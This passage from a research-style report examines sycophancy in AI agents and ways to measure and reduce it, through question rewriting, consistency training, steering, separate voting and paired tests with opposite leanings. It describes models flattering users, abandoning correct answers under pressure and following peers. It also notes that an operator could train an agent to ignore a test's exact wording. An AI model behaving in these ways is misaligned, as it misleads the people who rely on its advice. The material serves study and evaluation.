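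Despite these problems, claims are an easy way for agents to find each other. A new agent has no ratings, and no buyer can test every agent in a registry before choosing one. Hu and Rong note that claims can also cover facts that change too quickly for an outside authority to certify, such as whether an agent is available now.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) shows how well a market can work when customers' agents start from sellers' descriptions of their services. In this simulation, restaurants and contractors registered the descriptions, and the agents searched the listings, asked businesses about prices and features, and placed orders. A customer benefited only if an order met every requirement, and benefited less when the price was higher.

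When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search, several commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored other requirements. The researchers studied manipulation separately, so these results show the value of descriptions when sellers aren't trying to deceive. Results got worse as the search returned more businesses. Most models contacted only a few of them, which gives the initial descriptions more influence.

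A claim is informative if agents for which it is true make it more often than other agents do. Suppose 30% of translation agents can handle Finnish contracts. If 90% of those agents advertise this ability and 10% of the others do, an agent that advertises it has a 79% chance of having it. If 90% of the others advertise it too, the chance stays at 30%.

False claims are likely to be rarer when the first job exposes them. A client who receives an unusable translation can complain and leave, so an operator gains little of lasting value by falsely claiming that its agent knows Finnish. A client whose agent wrongly agrees with them may be satisfied, so operators can falsely advertise independence with little risk. Claims may therefore be reliable about languages, formats and prices but unreliable about independence, even on the same card.

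Deferring to a credential can be reasonable for a similar reason. Suppose the manager's agent judges legal translations correctly 70% of the time, and agents with a genuine certificate do so 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the manager's agent should usually accept the certified agent's judgement. If agents with fake certificates are right only 50% of the time, the manager's agent still does better by deferring to certificate holders as long as more than half of the certificates are genuine, because the holders are then right more than 70% of the time on average.

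The models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment may have learned to trust credentials from a world where most credentials mean something. That rule fails where credentials are easy to copy. Few ERC-8004 registrations list a service, which suggests that open registries already contain many empty claims. Hu and Rong propose using claims only to select candidates. This keeps claims useful for discovery but leaves open what the buyer should examine next to assess independence.

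### What a check of independence would have to cover

Neither a signature on the card nor cryptographic evidence that a certain model ran would show that an agent gives independent advice. Someone would have to test the agent's behaviour, and the test would need to cover at least the following:

- **Influence from the client.** The agent should reach the same conclusion whether the client leans towards the first supplier, leans towards the second or gives no view. The test should include repeated objections and stored preferences as well as a single remark.
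- **Influence from sellers and other agents.** An agent that ignores its client's opinion but follows praise in a listing isn't independent. The tester should change the wording, order, defaults and badges while keeping the offers the same, and should check whether any seller pays the agent's operator.
- **Response to good reasons.** The recommendation should still change when the client sets a new priority or supplies a delivery record.
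- **Search and selection of evidence.** The tester should examine which sources the agent consulted and which findings it left out.
- **The version tested.** The result should apply only to a pinned version of the agent, including its memory settings.

Such a test takes many cases. An agent that improperly changes its recommendation in 5% of cases has a 95% chance of passing any single case, and a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of passing 59 in a row. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% therefore needs 59 cases without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure. Each kind of pressure needs that many cases, and the cases should involve different tasks, because models usually respond to a repeated scene in the same way.

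Passing the test would support a narrower claim than "gives independent advice". The agent's card might state that a named tester found no unwarranted changes in 299 supplier comparisons when clients expressed an unsupported preference up to four times. The manager's agent could compare that statement with the job at hand, but would have little reason to assume the result also holds for a client who objects ten times or for a legal translation.

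## Ways to get independent advice and better grounds for trust

An office manager who wants independent advice can change the request, choose a model trained to defer less, keep several agents' answers separate, or require better evidence before letting an agent act. Changing the request is the easiest option and doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

### Asking without revealing a preference

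In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models are less sycophantic when the user asks a question instead of stating a view. They used 40 yes-or-no questions that had no clear answer, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds.

A language model turned each question into ten assertions, which were plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that…") or convictions ("I am convinced that…"). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the resulting 440 prompts ten times. Two models graded every answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum score of 15.

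Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to assertions scored higher, especially when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. The researchers put the gap at 24 percentage points, which would be 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. That is hard to reconcile with a median score of 1, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Questions also have a built-in advantage, because an answer can't agree too much with a view the user hasn't stated.

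The researchers then tried three ways to reduce sycophancy in answers to assertions. In the two-step method, one model rewrote the assertion as a question and passed only the question to a second model. In the one-step method, the answering model did the rewriting itself. In the third method, the researchers instructed the model to answer "without being sycophantic". The paper's statistical estimates imply that the two-step method cut the odds of an answer exceeding any given sycophancy score by about 81%, the one-step method by 62% and the instruction by 46%. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut the odds by only about 21%.

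The two-step method probably works best because the answering model never sees the user's view. In the simple model used earlier, an agent that repeats the manager's lean half the time is right 72.5% of the time. An agent that doesn't know the lean can't repeat it, so its accuracy returns to the 85% of its own judgement. The manager can still compare the recommendation with their own lean afterwards, and agreement is as informative as agreement from an independent agent.

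Dubois and colleagues didn't test this gain in accuracy, since their questions had no right answers. They also used single, artificial messages, and they warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user means. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Ask Don't Tell*, still recommends that developers add a rewriting instruction to their systems and that users ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

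Even the wording of a question can hint at the answer. "Is the first supplier better?" mentions only one supplier. In Parikh's tests of leading questions, models said yes less often when the neutral question named both options. The manager could instead ask, "Which of these two suppliers would cost us less over a year, including the cost of late deliveries?" They should also turn off the agent's memory, which may contain the preference they are trying to hide.

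A manager who hides their preference may also withhold context the agent needs. Perhaps the office's printers jam with some brands of paper, or the staff already know the first supplier's ordering system. If the manager leaves these facts out, the agent's advice will be independent but may not suit the office. The manager should instead state the facts and priorities without a conclusion, and provide the same kinds of facts about both suppliers. A colleague who doesn't know the manager's preference could write the request. If the manager just enjoys dealing with the first supplier, they can take that into account after reading the comparison.

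Evidence also works better when it is presented as a document than as an opinion. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models notes that supported the right answer to questions the models had got wrong. On average, the models corrected about 60% of their mistakes when the text appeared as a reference note, but about 49% when the same text began with "I think". The manager should therefore attach the delivery record instead of describing it from memory.

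Telling the agent not to be sycophantic is less reliable. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that in some settings this instruction reduced how often models abandoned a right answer for the user's mistaken belief, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But it sometimes made models uncertain about questions they had answered correctly.

### Training against deference

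Developers can reduce sycophancy with training aimed at the situations where it is common. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that after it added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject. The newer model also improved on other subjects. However, the classifier looked for willingness to push back and hold a position, so a needlessly contrary model could also score well.

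*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't require anyone to write ideal answers. The model first answers a question that includes no user opinion. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then add a line such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to answer as it did before. A second version trains the model to keep its internal activity the same, instead of its answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

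| Model | Training | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Accuracy with no user opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Consistent answers | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Consistent internal activity | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Consistent answers | 89.2% | 89.1% |
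| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Consistent internal activity | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older model's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Consistency training helped Gemma a lot without reducing its accuracy. Gemini was already more resistant, and its resistance improved by at most about 3 points while its accuracy fell by about 1 point. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text might learn to ignore too much. Their tests can't rule out that it would ignore users' correct suggestions, because every suggestion they tested was wrong.

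Ma and colleagues tested for this side effect. They trained four models to keep right answers when a user objected without evidence, then measured how often the models gave in to such objections and how often they accepted real evidence. Training made the models give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the model also accepted at least one form of evidence less often. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking test. After training, the share of right answers it gave up fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown a reference note fell by 54 points.

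Training on both skills together worked better, improving both in nine of the 16 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B on the fact-checking test, unsupported changes of mind fell by 26 points while acceptance of evidence rose slightly. But the training didn't work reliably. Qwen3 8B, which rarely gave in before training, improved on both skills in only one of its four question sets.

### Steering and room to reason

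Developers can also steer a model without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector of numbers to its internal activity as it answers. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) built such a vector from the difference between Llama 3 8B's internal activity when it agreed and when it disagreed. Steering cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, such as whether cats or dogs are better. But it cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Before steering, the model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often.

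In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) reused vectors that other researchers had made for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. On philosophical questions, the vectors for three critical roles reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. But random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims, some true and some false. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that got 17% of such claims wrong would have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right.

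Steering can also make a model less likely to correct its mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested steering on Qwen3 4B, which had to answer without reasoning. When a user asked whether the model was sure, steering reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Lee's main finding is that room to reason changes the effect of an objection. The user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model's reply was limited to either 96 or 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). With the short limit, Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With the long limit, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

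Whether an objection helps overall also depends on how accurate the model was at first. If its initial accuracy is a, it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share k of its right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

An objection raises accuracy when the initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), which is 76% at the rates for long replies. If an office manager's agent has those rates and starts at 85%, routinely asking "Are you sure?" would lower its accuracy to about 80%. But the rates depend on the task. On easier science questions, the same model gave up only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones, so an objection would help if initial accuracy was below 93%. The manager should let the agent reason at length, but can't assume that routinely challenging it improves its answers.

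### Keeping agents' answers separate

A manager who consults several agents should have each one record an answer before the agents communicate, so that they can't copy each other's mistakes. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, some agents chose without seeing earlier choices. When these agents were randomly split into two halves, both halves favoured nearly the same songs, so unstable judgement can't explain the herding in the other groups.

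Anonymous voting may help when agents exchange answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models, all but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.1, followed their peers more often in a named ballot than in an anonymous one. Five of the six also followed peers more when told those peers had additional information, which is often sensible. The manager could therefore remove names and badges but keep the evidence behind each answer. Mixing agreeable and argumentative agents is a weaker remedy, since it barely improved accuracy in the debates described earlier.

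Prompting an agent to resist its peers usually makes it less likely to learn from them. Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods on their 23 open models. The table shows how much each method changed MMLU results, in percentage points.

| Method | Right answers kept when peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate who gives another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
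| Question distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Decide on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The researchers wrote the "decide on the merits" prompt to avoid this trade-off, instructing models to favour neither the majority nor their own first answer, and to switch only for a reason they could name. Models still lost about two points of openness for every point of resistance they gained. Results for the five methods that asked for an immediate answer, and for using no method, fell close to a single line on each of the three tests (R² of 0.80 to 0.90). A prompt can move a model along that line, but it gives the model no new evidence about who is right.

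Reflection can still improve accuracy overall, even though it makes an agent less open to correction. On MMLU, it does so only if wrong peers contradict the agent's right answers about twice as often as right peers contradict its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, reflection raised resistance to wrong peers by 10 points and lowered openness to right peers by 8, so it helps even if the two situations are equally common.

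Reasoning first was the only method that improved both figures on MMLU, though neither gain was statistically significant across all subjects. The gains were clear only in mathematics and the physical sciences, where models can often work out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo expect that searching for information or using a tool would help with other questions, but they haven't tested this. For the office manager, that suggests having each agent add up the quotes and look up the delivery records before it reads another agent's recommendation.

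### Matching safeguards to the purchase

These remedies improve the advice, but the manager must still decide how far to trust an unfamiliar agent with the purchase. Hu and Rong propose four tiers of safeguards, T0 to T3, with higher tiers for actions that could do more harm. Suppose the manager hires an outside agent to buy paper. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Tier | The agent's task | Main safeguards |
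|---|---|---|
| T0 | Search catalogues and draft a comparison | The agent's own description and any credentials; read-only access |
| T1 | Place a $200 order that the office can return | A signed instruction, narrow permissions, secure receipts, a small refundable deposit and a minimum rating for higher limits |
| T2 | Sign a $20,000 annual contract | Technical proof or approval by several checkers, short-lived permissions, and a deposit or insurance matched to the worst-case loss |
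| T3 | Buy supplies on which lives depend | All of these, plus accredited credentials, human control, backup agents and limits that nobody can override |

A paper order would never reach T3, but a hospital's order for oxygen might. Each ground for trust settles a different part of the purchase:

- Claims help the manager find agents that offer to buy office supplies.
- Ratings show how satisfied earlier clients were, or how good the advice was if the marketplace checked outcomes.
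- Proof can show that the manager authorised the order, or that a particular program processed particular offers.
- Collateral gives the manager some compensation if someone can prove that the agent broke a rule.
- Limits on permissions cap the loss. An agent that can spend only $200 can't sign the annual contract, however bad its judgement.

None of these shows that the agent would have recommended the same supplier if the manager had preferred the other one. Proof is the easiest to misread. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed with PayPal and other companies, uses a signed "mandate" to record what a user has authorised, such as a spending limit and the contents of a shopping cart. Hu and Rong point out that a mandate proves authorisation, not that the agent reasoned correctly before the payment. The mandate would still be valid if the agent chose the first supplier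 only because the manager liked it.

Proof of the computation has the same limitation. The manager's remark is part of the agent's input, so secure hardware would correctly certify that the stated model received it and produced the recommendation. The record could still help indirectly if it covers the agent's whole input, including its memory, because a reviewer could then check whether the manager's preference was there. If it wasn't, and the agent couldn't have inferred it from the rest of the input, the reviewer can rule out deference to that preference.

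The tiers also don't account for decisions people make on the agent's advice. They classify what the agent does, so drafting a comparison falls under T0 even if the manager then signs a $20,000 contract because of it. A buyer should choose the level of scrutiny by the value of the decision, whether the agent or a person carries it out.

### Testing an agent with opposite leanings

A buyer can measure deference directly by giving an agent the same case twice, with the user leaning a different way each time. Buchan's experiment shows why both versions are necessary. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than films, which looks sycophantic, but it usually disagreed when the user preferred films, so it had a stable preference. Other models often fail such a test. Yao and colleagues cite earlier research in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict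 the user took in 48% of cases.

The office manager could run the test as follows:

1. Choose 100 supplier comparisons in which one offer is clearly better, using documents from past purchases.
2. Give the agent each case in two fresh sessions with memory turned off. Keep everything the same except one sentence, "I'm leaning towards the first supplier" or "I'm leaning towards the second supplier".
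3. Give it each case twice more without a leaning, to see how often its recommendation changes by chance.
4. Count how many pairs of recommendations differ, and in which direction.

Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the agent makes the same recommendation both times in 71, follows the stated leaning both times in 27, and goes against it both times in 2. Then 29% of the recommendations change. Only 4% change when no leaning is stated, so chance explains few of these changes.

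To estimate deference, the manager subtracts the 2 cases from the 27, which gives 25%. In the simple model, this difference estimates d, the chance that the agent ignores its own judgement and repeats the lean. If the agent's own judgement favours the first supplier with probability a, it recommends that supplier with probability d + (1 − d)a when the manager leans towards it and (1 − d)a when the manager leans away from it, a difference of d. Random changes go in both directions equally often, so they cancel out on average.

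With 100 cases, the 95% range around this estimate is roughly 16% to 34%. If d is 0.25 and the manager's lean is right 60% of the time, the lean has a 79% chance of being right when the agent agrees with it, compared with 89% when an independent agent agrees.

A changed recommendation needs more careful interpretation when two offers are nearly equal, because a sensible agent may let the manager's view decide if managers like this one are usually right. If the manager is right 60% of the time, their lean justifies a switch only if the agent was less than 60% confident in its own choice. The test uses clear cases for this reason. The manager should also compare the reasons in each pair of reports, since an agent can keep its recommendation but mention different drawbacks.

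Since a stubborn agent would also get a low score, the manager should add a genuine document that reverses the right answer in some cases. Suppose two agents get these results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deference to a stated leaning | 25% | 3% |
| Recommendations corrected after new evidence | 90% | 40% |

Agent B is safer for a manager who can't avoid revealing a preference and rarely receives new evidence. A manager who can hide the preference is probably better off with agent A. Hiding it removes agent A's weakness, but nothing in the request can make up for agent B's failure to use evidence.

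An operator could train its agent to ignore the exact words "I'm leaning towards", so the buyer should vary the wording and repeat the test after each update.

The manager can also check a single important order by asking the agent twice, leaning toward a different supplier each time. In the simple model, if the agent recommends the same supplier both times, that recommendation is right 85% of the time, the same as an independent agent's. If each recommendation follows the stated leaning, the two answers don't show which supplier is better, and the manager should ask again without a leaning or pay for a separate check.
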